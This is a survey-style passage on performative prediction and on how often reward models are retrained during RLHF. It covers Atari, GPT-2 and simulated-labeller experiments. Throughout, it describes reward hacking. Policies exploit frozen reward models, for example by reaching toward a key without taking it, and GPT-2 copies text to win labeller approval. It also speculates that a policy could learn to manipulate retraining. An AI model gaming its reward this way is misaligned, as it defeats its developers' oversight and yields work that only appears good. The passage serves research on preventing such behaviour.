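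A stable point need not be the best one. With θ' = 1 + 0.5θ, the stable point θ = 2 is also the best, because the only error left there is random noise. In the paper's biased coin example, the two points differ. The coin leans by μ + εθ, where θ is the lean the model predicts, so a stronger prediction makes the coin more lopsided. With μ and ε both 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the predicted and actual leans are equal. But the average error is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model overstates the coin's actual lean of 0.27, because the stronger prediction makes the coin easier to predict.

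Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the best model are close when ε is small and γ is large. Even then, "best" means lowest error, and a bank could lower its error by making its customers' lives more predictable.

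### Deploying every update or waiting

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, distinguished updating a model from deploying it, since only deployment changes the data. Greedy deployment releases the model after each update on a single new data point. Lazy deployment makes many updates on data collected under the last released model before releasing the next, and the number of updates between releases grows as training goes on.

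Both methods reach the stable point when ε < γ/β, but the lazy one uses fewer deployments and may need more data. Suppose the lazy method's wait between deployments grows with the square of the number of deployments so far, and the target is a typical distance of 0.01 from the stable point. Ignoring constants, the bounds give about 10,000 data points and 10,000 deployments for the greedy method, and about a million data points and 100 deployments for the lazy one.

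When the data react weakly to the model, greedy deployment is close to ordinary training and works better than lazy deployment. But its pull towards the stable point is proportional to γ − εβ, which approaches zero as ε approaches the limit. In the example above, the pull is 0.8 at ε = 0.2 and 0.1 at ε = 0.9. Lazy deployment fits each model to fixed data, so its progress between releases doesn't depend on ε. It also recovers faster from a bad starting point.

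The experiments showed the same pattern. In the credit simulator, where γ/β was about 0.01, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100, far beyond the range the theory covers. The second comparison is harder to interpret because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose the greedy method's step sizes without allowing for how the data would react. On artificial data, short waits between deployments gave faster progress early on, but long waits did better later. If reward models behave the same way, a developer should revise the reward model often at the start of a project and less often once it is roughly right.

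Later papers extended the convergence results to more of the algorithms people use in practice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, covers several of them, including clipped gradients, which cap the size of each update, and a method for cases in which how the data reacts changes over time. According to the survey, updates on single data points are worth studying because whoever trains a model can't sample the whole distribution at once.

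### What retraining settles on

All these guarantees need a weak reaction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what happens when the model's influence is strong but some part of the outcome doesn't depend on it. On a video site, watch time depends partly on how prominently the site shows a video and partly on how good the video is. In Hardt's model, retraining changes the prediction f for a video of quality q to

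f' = (a·q + b·f) / (1 + δ)

where a is the strength of the independent signal, b the strength of the feedback, and δ a penalty on large predictions that the developer chooses. Retraining converges if b is smaller in size than 1 + δ, and it settles at a·q/(1 + δ − b).

If 90% of watch time comes from the site's own ranking and 10% from quality, then b = 0.9 and a = 0.1. Without a penalty, the prediction converges to q, but slowly, because the initial error shrinks by only 10% per round and so halves about every seven rounds. If b rises to 2, the prediction diverges under retraining. A penalty of δ = 4 makes it converge again, but to q/30, which keeps the videos in the right order but makes their scores far too small.

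If these were a reward model's scores, their size would matter too, because dividing them by 30 would affect the policy in the same way as multiplying the KL penalty by 30.

This result has two limits that matter for RLHF. First, if feedback is stronger for some items than for others, even the order can be wrong. For example, if two answers have independent signals of 1.0 and 0.8, and only the second has feedback, at b = 0.5, then without a penalty they settle at 1.0 and 1.6, and the answer with the weaker signal ranks higher. Second, an independent signal isn't necessarily a good one, since a bias that all labellers share also counts as independent.

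Hardt also shows how to tell where the process is heading after two rounds. Without a penalty, the second change divided by the first equals b. This ratio is 0.5, 1.2 or −1.2 in the table above. A ratio above 1 is a sign of a runaway, and a ratio below −1 is a sign of widening swings. In practice the measurements are noisy, and the method fails if the feedback changes between rounds.

The same argument applies to language models trained on text from earlier models. If 10% of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model's text distribution and the human one shrinks by 10% per round. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and each further halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the one before. These figures assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round.

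### When the people being tracked change too

Applicants change their data, but the bank's goal stays the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models an assistant that learns its user's values while also influencing them. The assistant's estimate of those values moves towards the user's current values at a rate λ. The user's values move towards that estimate at a rate α, and towards whatever suits the user's changing circumstances at a rate w.

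If circumstances drift at a steady speed v, two gaps open up:

gap between assistant and user = v/λ

gap between user and circumstances = v·(α + λ)/(λ·w)

The assistant lags behind the user, as any learner lags behind a moving target. The user also lags behind circumstances, and the assistant increases that lag by pulling the user backwards. With the paper's default rates (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05) and a speed of 0.002, the assistant is 0.02 behind the user and the user is 0.08 behind circumstances. Without the assistant's influence, the user would be 0.04 behind. Doubling λ reduces the user's lag from 0.08 to 0.06, but no value of λ brings it below 0.04.

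The first formula does not include the influence α, so a developer who checks only how well the assistant matches its user's current values would get the same result whether or not the assistant was holding the user back.

The influence also slows recovery from sudden change. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, abruptly shifted their circumstances, and counted the steps until the average benefit to users returned to 90% of its old level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Solving the equations for a single user shows that the slowest part of the error halves about every 32 steps with the default rates, but only about every 165 steps with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05.

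Faster learning by the assistant always helps in these equations. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in reality it could cause oscillation, but their single-user equations can't produce it, because both rates of recovery are real numbers whatever the settings. The equations leave out the delay between measuring a user's values and acting on the measurement. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that the assistant only ever pulls users towards their past. An assistant that helped people understand new circumstances would have the opposite effect, so the finding that influence does harm follows largely from this assumption. They used no data from real users.

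### From applicants to policies

None of these papers trained a policy against a reward model, so applying them to RLHF is an inference. The reward model corresponds roughly to the bank's rule, the policy to the applicants, and the KL penalty to the difficulty of changing one's data. In the credit simulator, applicants shift a feature by ε times its weight, and ε is higher when changes are easier. By analogy, a weaker KL penalty should make the policy's outputs more sensitive to the reward model and retraining less stable.

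The numerical value of the threshold γ/β doesn't apply to large neural networks, because it requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere and theirs does not. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But a policy usually continues training from its previous parameters, so its outputs depend on earlier reward models and on how long it has trained. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions to systems with this kind of memory, but these need their own conditions.

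A bigger difference between strategic classification and AI training is whether the party being judged can affect the labels. The bank eventually finds out who repaid, and in these models applicants can't change whether they repay by opening extra credit cards. In AI training, a policy can affect the labels as well as the data by writing answers that look better to labellers than they are.

Letting the other side lead is also of doubtful benefit in RLHF. The bank gained from following because applicants held back, knowing that it would refit its rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores the next reward model, so a developer who updates the reward model faster than the policy would be following a leader that does not hold back. This is close to the situation in which Gauthier and colleagues found alignment collapse. Scoring the policy only after refitting the reward model would let the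 policy learn from the reaction. It might then learn to hold back, as the applicants did, or to provoke the reaction that earns the most reward, as the drivers did.

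## Atari agents and GPT-2: reward models frozen or retrained during the run

Researchers first compared frozen reward models with retrained ones on simulated robots and Atari games, several years before companies used reward models to train chat assistants. Games suit this comparison because they have scores. Researchers can hide the score from the policy, train it on a reward model instead, and then use the score to measure how well it actually plays.

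### Learning to play from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. The reward model kept training on these choices while the policy kept producing new clips for people to compare.

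On the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The Atari runs used 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours of human time, and the results were more mixed. In many of the other experiments, a program made the comparisons instead of people and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

Christiano and colleagues asked for most labels early because they wanted a decent reward model from the start, but they also wanted some labels for situations that only a better player would reach. An Atari run began with 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's play. The labelling rate then fell to half its initial level by 5 million frames and to a third by 10 million. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that the many old labels wouldn't outweigh the new ones.

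To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" repeated the tasks with all the comparisons collected at the beginning. The policies did badly, even though the number of labels was the same or nearly so (5,000 instead of 5,500 on Atari). In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

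Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the policy met changed as it trained. In Pong, that part was probably the harm of missing the ball, since an untrained player loses points constantly and hardly ever wins one. Once a policy never misses, such a stale reward model can't guide it any further. A KL penalty would not have helped, because it would have kept the policy close to its starting point, which was random play.

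However, these reward models were trained only on beginner-level play. The experiment does not show whether a reward model could be frozen safely after training that continued until the policy played competently.

### What policies did to a finished reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, retrained the reward model during the run on nine games. Their policies first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained against the reward model for 50 million steps, split into 500 rounds. The reward model stayed fixed during each round, while the policy went through about 25,000 updates, and then trained on all the comparisons collected so far before the next round began. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them from before the first round, so each revision added about 13 new ones on average.

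They then took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game, and did much worse in three, even though a frozen reward model doesn't change while the policy is learning. Policies trained alongside their reward models averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. When policies were trained against frozen reward models in the same games, the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed.

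Ibarz and colleagues trace the weakness partly to timing. The learned reward generally tracked the true one well over 1,000 steps, but it matched less closely over 25 steps because the reward model didn't identify exactly which moment had earned the points. If the reward model gives some reward for reaching towards a key as well as for picking it up, a policy can collect reward indefinitely by reaching, drawing back and reaching again without taking the key.

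When the reward model was still training, this kind of trick didn't last. Once the policy used it often, clips of it were sent for comparison and labelled as worse. Performance sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but it later recovered. Exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen, as in these three runs.

A dozen new comparisons per revision is very few, but may have been enough because the exploit was easy to detect. The policy used it so often that it showed up throughout a random sample of clips, and a program that knew the true score labelled those clips correctly every time. The same number of comparisons might not correct a fault that is rare or that people can't recognise in a two-second clip.

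In the runs with human labellers, new labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, but the reward model still trained after each round, so most of its revisions used no new information. In most games these policies did about as well as those trained with simulated labels, and in Beamrider they did better. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, but Ibarz and colleagues don't attribute this to the delay. The labellers' preferences differed from the games' scoring, and faster retraining would only have taught those preferences sooner. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes got more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the policy became passive.

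Retraining also didn't make the reward model as good a training signal as the real score. A policy trained on Hero's actual points reached about 106,000, three times as many as the policy trained with the retrained reward model. The comparison favors the real score, since annotators judged less than 1% of the policy's play, but a run without persistent exploitation can still fall far short of what it could achieve.

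At the time, people took these experiments as a case for keeping humans in the training loop. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that labels collected during training let the user catch exploits and keep the reward model accurate on the policy's current behavior. They wanted the policy to help decide when it needed feedback, because providing feedback in time could otherwise cost too much. They also said that one of the biggest open questions was whether better reward models could stop this kind of exploitation in practice.

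In the frozen-model experiment, Ibarz and colleagues both stopped revising the reward model and paired it with a new policy that hadn't learned alongside it. Either change might have caused the collapse. Continuing to train the original policy against the frozen reward model would have helped to show which.

### GPT-2, where fresh labels mattered for some tasks

The same question was more practical for language models, since people had to read every text they compared. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book so that it sounded happy or so that it was vividly descriptive. In the other two, it had to summarise Reddit posts or news articles. For each prompt, labellers chose the best of four outputs.

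Every run lasted 2 million episodes, where an episode is one prompt and one output. In the offline version, the reward model trained once on outputs of the original GPT-2 and never changed. In the online version, it trained once at the start and then 19 more times on labelled data that included the current policy's outputs. For summarisation, the policy trained on roughly 200 batches per revision on average, but about half of the revisions fell in the first 30% of the run, when the policy was changing fastest.

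In the online version, policy training paused if labels fell behind schedule and resumed once enough had arrived, so it could not run far ahead of the reward model's updates. Each update retrained the reward model from the original language model, with one pass through all the labels collected so far. A mistake in one reward model could therefore reach the next through the labels or the outputs chosen for labelling, but not through its parameters.

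The results, as the share of cases in which labellers preferred the online policy:

| Task | Labels | Online preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

So the 19 revisions barely improved style but improved summaries a fair amount. (For Reddit, the paper's introduction gives 71%.) The offline Reddit summaries were also often inaccurate. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data. Their policies did about as well with 5,000 labels as with 20,000, and earlier work had shown that a language model can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. If GPT-2 already represents the difference between cheerful and gloomy prose, a few labels are enough to teach the reward model to use that distinction, and it can recognise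 cheerfulness in sentences unlike those it trained on.

Summaries are harder in this respect because a good one has to be true to its source. The policy also changed the kind of text it wrote. By the end of training, 71% of the sentences in the online policies' Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries were copied whole from the source. The original GPT-2 copied much less, so a reward model trained only on GPT-2's outputs would have had few examples of the kind of summary it later had to score. That is probably a large part of why fresh labels helped, although the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

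The size of the gain is uncertain too. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs varied a lot and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive. The noise is obvious in one comparison on Reddit posts, where labellers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

The copying was itself a failure that retraining didn't correct. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, which is not a believable measure of quality. Their instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some apparently checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Each new batch of labels then rewarded copying again, so retraining kept the reward model matched to the labellers' preferences without correcting their bias towards copying.

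Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the speed of the loop for their failure to notice the problem. Labels went straight into training, which left little time to check them, and a careless labeller's choices might already have shaped the reward model before the team identified that person. The team often discovered drops in label quality only after a run had finished. A bug in any one of the three processes (labelling, reward-model training, policy training) also broke the whole system. For future work, they recommended a middle course: collect a batch of labels, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect the next batch from the new policy.

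In the same project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards whatever the reward model scored lowest. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote little else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it was over.

No revision of the reward model would have helped, because with the sign reversed, a more accurate reward model leads the policy to bad text more reliably. The rule that paused training when labels ran short would not have helped either, since it counted labels and did not check the outputs. Somebody had to read a few samples during the night and be able to stop the run. The fast loop needed only a few hours to do all the damage, while the people in the slow loop who could have caught it went a whole night between checks.

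### When a program supplies the labels

Labels take less human work if a program can produce them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for traffic lights, robots and code generation, among other tasks. A person ranks the available measurements by importance, for instance queue length and then average waiting time. The program compares two stretches of behaviour on the most important measurement and moves to the next only if they are nearly equal on the first. A reward model then trains on these comparisons.

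Bukharin and colleagues warn that when the first policy is random or poor, the comparisons cover a biased sample of behaviour. They propose repeating the process in rounds, each time comparing the latest policy's behaviour and adapting the reward model to it. They used this method in the traffic experiments, where four sets of lights learned together and outperformed lights trained on conventional hand-weighted rewards. That comparison doesn't show how much the extra rounds contributed. The method took only about 25% longer on average than training on a hand-weighted reward, which suggests that the extra rounds need not add much time. However, the new labels are only as good as the ranking used to produce them, and that ranking stays fixed however often the reward model is retrained.

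### Training a second policy from scratch

The evidence so far favours retraining during the run, but nearly all of it judges a reward model by the policy that trained beside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) asked whether that is a fair test. They let a policy and a reward model learn together, froze the reward model, and trained a new, randomly initialised policy on it. Ibarz and colleagues had run the same check on Atari, but McKinney and colleagues also varied the conditions to see what caused failures.

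Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. Each run used 2,000 simulated comparisons, collected in 50 rounds. They varied the first policy's total training from 1 million steps to 8 million. Because the number of rounds was fixed, the revision interval grew from 20,000 steps to 160,000. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each.

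More training between revisions improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. Someone judging only by the original runs would have chosen the long interval, which produced the least useful reward models.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of clips being compared. In the longest runs, the first policy ran well most of the time, so most clips showed good running. The shorter runs gave a more even mix of bad, middling and good. A new policy starts out flailing, and a reward model trained on few clips of flailing can't reliably score which kind is closer to running. The first policy never had this problem because the reward model learned about each stage as the policy improved.

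This shows that infrequent revision has a drawback that the first policy's score doesn't reflect, though it isn't a clean test of the revision interval because the runs with long intervals were also longer overall. It also complicates Christiano and colleagues' decision to discard all but the latest 3,000 labels. Dropping old labels keeps the reward model focused on current behaviour, but it also removes the labels that describe bad play. Ibarz and colleagues kept every comparison and still saw the frozen reward models fail in three games, so keeping old labels doesn't fully solve the problem.

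A second experiment shows the mechanism more plainly. A policy moves around a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inner half. Because it mostly stays there, the reward model gets few comparisons from the outer half and can give those squares almost any score. Sometimes it scores one of them higher than anything inside. The first policy still does well, but a new policy trained fully against the reward model may go to that square and get a true reward near zero. Averaging five reward models fixed the problem in this grid, because their random errors outside tended to cancel. Every new policy then did at least as well as the one before it. The averaging made almost no difference to the first policy, so a developer watching only that policy would not have seen its benefit.

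*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a related failure in which no policy had adapted to the reward model. The reward models were trained directly on the true rewards from an expert's play. One closely matched the true reward in its training setting but had learned a different rule, and its outputs were badly off when the setting changed. Many rules give the same rewards in the situations a competent player visits, so data from those situations isn't enough to distinguish them.

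McKinney and colleagues point out that none of this need matter to someone who wants only the first policy and can throw the reward model away. It does matter to a developer who plans to reuse the reward model on a larger model, with a different algorithm, or after going back to an earlier checkpoint. For that developer, a good first run is weak evidence, because it shows only that the reward model guided one policy through one run while being revised along the way. The direct way to test whether the final version can guide another policy is to freeze it, train a fresh policy on it, and judge the result with independent labels.

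It is unclear how far this result applies to language models. A new policy in HalfCheetah starts from random movements, whereas a new policy in RLHF starts from a competent language model and usually stays fairly close to it, so it passes through less behavior unfamiliar to the reward model. HalfCheetah also has a very simple true reward. The result didn't hold in every small task either. In another grid, of 10 by 10 squares, training the first policy for longer did no clear harm to the new ones.

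Retraining worked better in a later test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function, then trains new policies on it from different random starting points. In simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar management and pandemic response, the new policies came close to the best possible performance. However, performance on the blood-sugar task deteriorated when a new policy trained for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for about as long as the policies that shaped the reward function, so a reward model needs a record of how much training it has been tested against.

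## Simulated preferences: what more frequent retraining gains

The Atari and GPT-2 experiments compared retraining with not retraining, so they don't show whether eight revisions are better than four. Testing several schedules with human labellers would require paying for new labels for every run. Researchers who have compared schedules mostly used a gold reward model for the labels instead.

### A formula for training in stages

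Gao and colleagues worked out what to expect before running any such experiment. With one fixed reward model, their gold score followed d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Now suppose a developer divides the same distance into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each. Every stage covers a distance of d/k, so it adds

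(d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k))

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, adding up k equal stages gives

gold score = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

At any given distance, the gain over a single reward model is b · d · log k. The score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = k · exp(a/b − 1). This is k times as far out as with one reward model, and the peak score is also k times as high.

The table uses a = 0.33 and b = 0.1, which are invented values that put the first peak near d = 10.

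| Stages (k) | Score at d = 10 | Score at d = 20 | Peak at d = | Score at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 80 | 8.0 |

Continuing training from d = 10 to d = 20 makes the policy worse with one reward model but better with four. But at a fixed distance, each doubling of k adds the same amount, about 0.7 at d = 10. Going from four stages to eight therefore gains only as much as going from one to two, and it takes four extra rounds of labelling instead of one.

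In the formula, Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same in every stage, so each new reward model has to be as reliable for the current policy as the first one was for the original. That presumably requires as many labels in each stage as in the first, so eight stages would need eight times as many labels. A developer who split a fixed number of labels eight ways would get worse reward models, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

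They also assume that distances add up, because in their runs the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. This is reasonable if the policy keeps moving in the same direction. But if a new reward model makes the policy undo something it learned earlier, it could move closer to the starting model.

Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some maximum k, and they expect it to fail when stages become very short. The curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so the formula predicts an arbitrarily high score if training is split into enough stages. With the constants above, a million stages would give a score of about 15 at d = 10. Gao and colleagues also tried a curve with log(1 + d) in place of log d, which starts with a finite slope, but it extrapolated much worse. Under that curve,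 k stages would give d · (a − b · log(1 + d/k)), which never exceeds a · d for any k. The case for very frequent retraining therefore depends on the curve's shape near d = 0, where Gao and colleagues trust their fit least.

Retraining also doesn't reduce one kind of error. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus random noise. Training the policy for a high score then selects partly for noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, only 80% of any rise in the score reflects higher true quality. Each new reward model has its own noise, so the shortfall recurs at every stage. Gao and colleagues attribute this loss to the constant a, which k doesn't affect.

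### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the procedure for four rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer of each pair. They trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated almost every version with eight random seeds.

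In the best version, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence. Most of the improvement came early, and most methods gained little after the third round. Every version still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

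Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold scores, which revealed a mismatch that the averages partly hid. In every round, this mismatch shrank at first as the policy moved towards the kind of output in the latest comparisons, then grew again as the policy moved further.

#### Old labels and new ones

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data: only the latest 1,000 comparisons, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and it was already ahead in the second round. The sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

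These versions help to separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. A fourth-round reward model trained on just the latest data used the same number of labels as the first-round one, yet the policy held up much better against it. So newer comparisons helped even when their number stayed the same, although this version had only four seeds. The pooled data and the mixed sample came from the same rounds and differed mainly in size, so most of the gap between their results is probably due to the number of labels.

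The number of comparisons was bound to matter here, because 1,000 is fewer than the 2,000 or so that a reward model needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments to do much better than chance. A developer with 100,000 comparisons would probably gain less from pooling. Reusing old labels doesn't replace collecting more. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model with four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, the gold score didn't change, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

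Other work also favours keeping old data. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), the policy did better when the reward model trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons than when it trained on either alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that reward models for a chat product became more accurate overall as batches accumulated, even though each scored only 50–60% on batches collected after its training. But Wolf and colleagues used a gold reward model as the labeller, so their experiment couldn't show the harm that old labels do after the target changes.

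#### Combining reward models

Keeping every comparison makes each reward model slower to train than the last. Wolf and colleagues looked for a way to keep earlier information with less computation by combining the reward models. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest of those scores, or averaged the models' parameters to make a single new model.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining models from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round their results came close to those from pooling the data. Both methods require running every old reward model on every answer, which moves computation from reward-model training into the fast loop.

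#### Restarting the policy

Results depended heavily on where the policy started each round, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When the policy continued from where the last round ended, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted each round but trained on data sampled in the same way improved in every round.

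Wolf and colleagues think that long training had made the policy's outputs too uniform. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy tries, so a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has little to learn from, even with an accurate reward model. They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. With this method, results improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

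The staged formula assumes that the policy carries on from one stage to the next, as it did in the version that failed. Under the formula, such a policy can still fail if the stages are too long. With the constants in the table, one stage of d = 40 runs well past its peak and ends at about −1.6, and a second stage of the same length brings the total to −3.1. Replacing the reward model helps a continuing policy if the replacement comes before the damage. Wolf and colleagues varied the number of rounds but not their length, so their experiment doesn't show whether shorter rounds would have kept the continuing policies from failing.

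Restarting also limits how far the policy can get, because each round discards the previous policy's training and repeats it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes another trade-off, in an experiment that also pooled the data and restarted the policy. In early rounds, training amplified an unwanted bias until nearly every answer showed it. Most new comparisons were then between two biased answers, so they did little to train the reward model to prefer the biased style. In later rounds, the restarted policy picked up less of the bias, but its win rate also improved less.

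Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee from performative prediction generally doesn't cover RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. The improvement over four rounds is therefore an experimental result, and no theorem guarantees that it would continue or settle.

### Retraining without new labels

Fresh labels are the expensive part of retraining, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to do without them. They kept the original comparisons but gave more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, the weight is

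w = [ π(A|x) · π(B|x) ] / [ π₀(A|x) · π₀(B|x) ]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model, which wrote both answers. If training has made A three times as likely and B twice as likely, the pair counts six times. If each has become half as likely, the pair counts a quarter. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Given enough data, the weighted average over old pairs equals the plain average over pairs that the current policy would write.

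#### Why more of the old data isn't enough

Ackermann and colleagues argue for reweighting on the grounds that the ordinary reward model is not consistent after the first policy update. In statistics, an estimate is consistent if it approaches the right value as the data grow without limit.

A reward model that is too simple to represent human judgement exactly has to accept errors on some answers to be more accurate on others. Training on the starting model's answers finds the best trade-off for those answers. Once the policy's answers change, a different trade-off would be better. No number of extra labels on the old answers will lead to it, but training with the weights does approach it.

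In a small demonstration, a reward model with four hidden units scored points on a plane. It was accurate near the starting policy, but true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away. Two reweighted retrainings brought the policy close to the best possible reward.

The argument depends on the reward model being too limited to represent the judgements exactly. With unlimited data, a reward model that could do so would fit the old and new answers equally well. Ackermann and colleagues also say that a consistent reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy reaches the optimum.

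#### What happened with language models

In the language-model experiments, the reward model's training data came from about 278,000 pairs of answers, labelled by a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. The policy trained on 100,000 samples, the reward model trained again on the reweighted labels, and the policy carried on. The gold model also judged how often the policy's answer beat a reference answer:

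| Policy and task | One reward model | Two in turn | Three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds (three). When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the gold reward model for both labelling and judging, the win rate still rose from 57.0% to 62.9% and then 70.4%. Two retrainings lengthened a run of about nine hours by less than a fifth. The gains flattened as more reward models were used, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. A single run with Pythia 1B reached 71.7% with three reward models, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five.

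The improvement is clear for summaries, but it's much less clear that the weights caused it. Raw weights are unusable for long answers because they multiply over every token, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. If training made each token just 5% more likely in two answers of 100 tokens each, the pair would get a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore used a version of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. No pair could then get a weight above about 1.002, and even a pair that had become a million times less likely would get 0.986, so the retrained reward models learned from almost the same data as the first one.

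Something else changed at each retraining. The KL penalty normally holds the policy near the starting model, but Ackermann and colleagues moved its reference point to the current policy, on the grounds that the new reward model would be accurate there. A single-seed comparison on Pythia 1B separates this change from the rest:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Resetting the critic and optimiser only | 60.0% |
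| Moving the KL reference, old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for most of the difference between ordinary training and the full method with two reward models. Merely weakening the original KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method. Flattening the weights less gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, though one would expect a trend if the weights produced most of the gain. A new reward model trained on nearly the same data might still help if its random errors differed from the old one's, because the policy would lose whatever it had gained by exploiting the old errors. Ackermann and colleagues didn't test that.

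#### Why longer intervals did better

Ackermann and colleagues then varied how many samples the policy trained on before each retraining. The long interval gave a higher final gold score and a higher score at the same KL divergence. Shorter intervals were ahead only near the beginning, much as short waits between deployments were in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' artificial data. Ackermann and colleagues' theory, taken alone, implies that retraining after every policy update would be ideal, and they had adopted longer intervals only because retraining that often would take too much computing.

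Their suggested explanation concerns the critic, whose predictions of reward become useless when the reward model changes. They therefore reset the critic at each retraining, and its errors then stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples. This means the policy has a poor critic for about a fifth of its training if the developer retrains every 100,000 samples, and about four-fifths if the developer retrains every 25,000.

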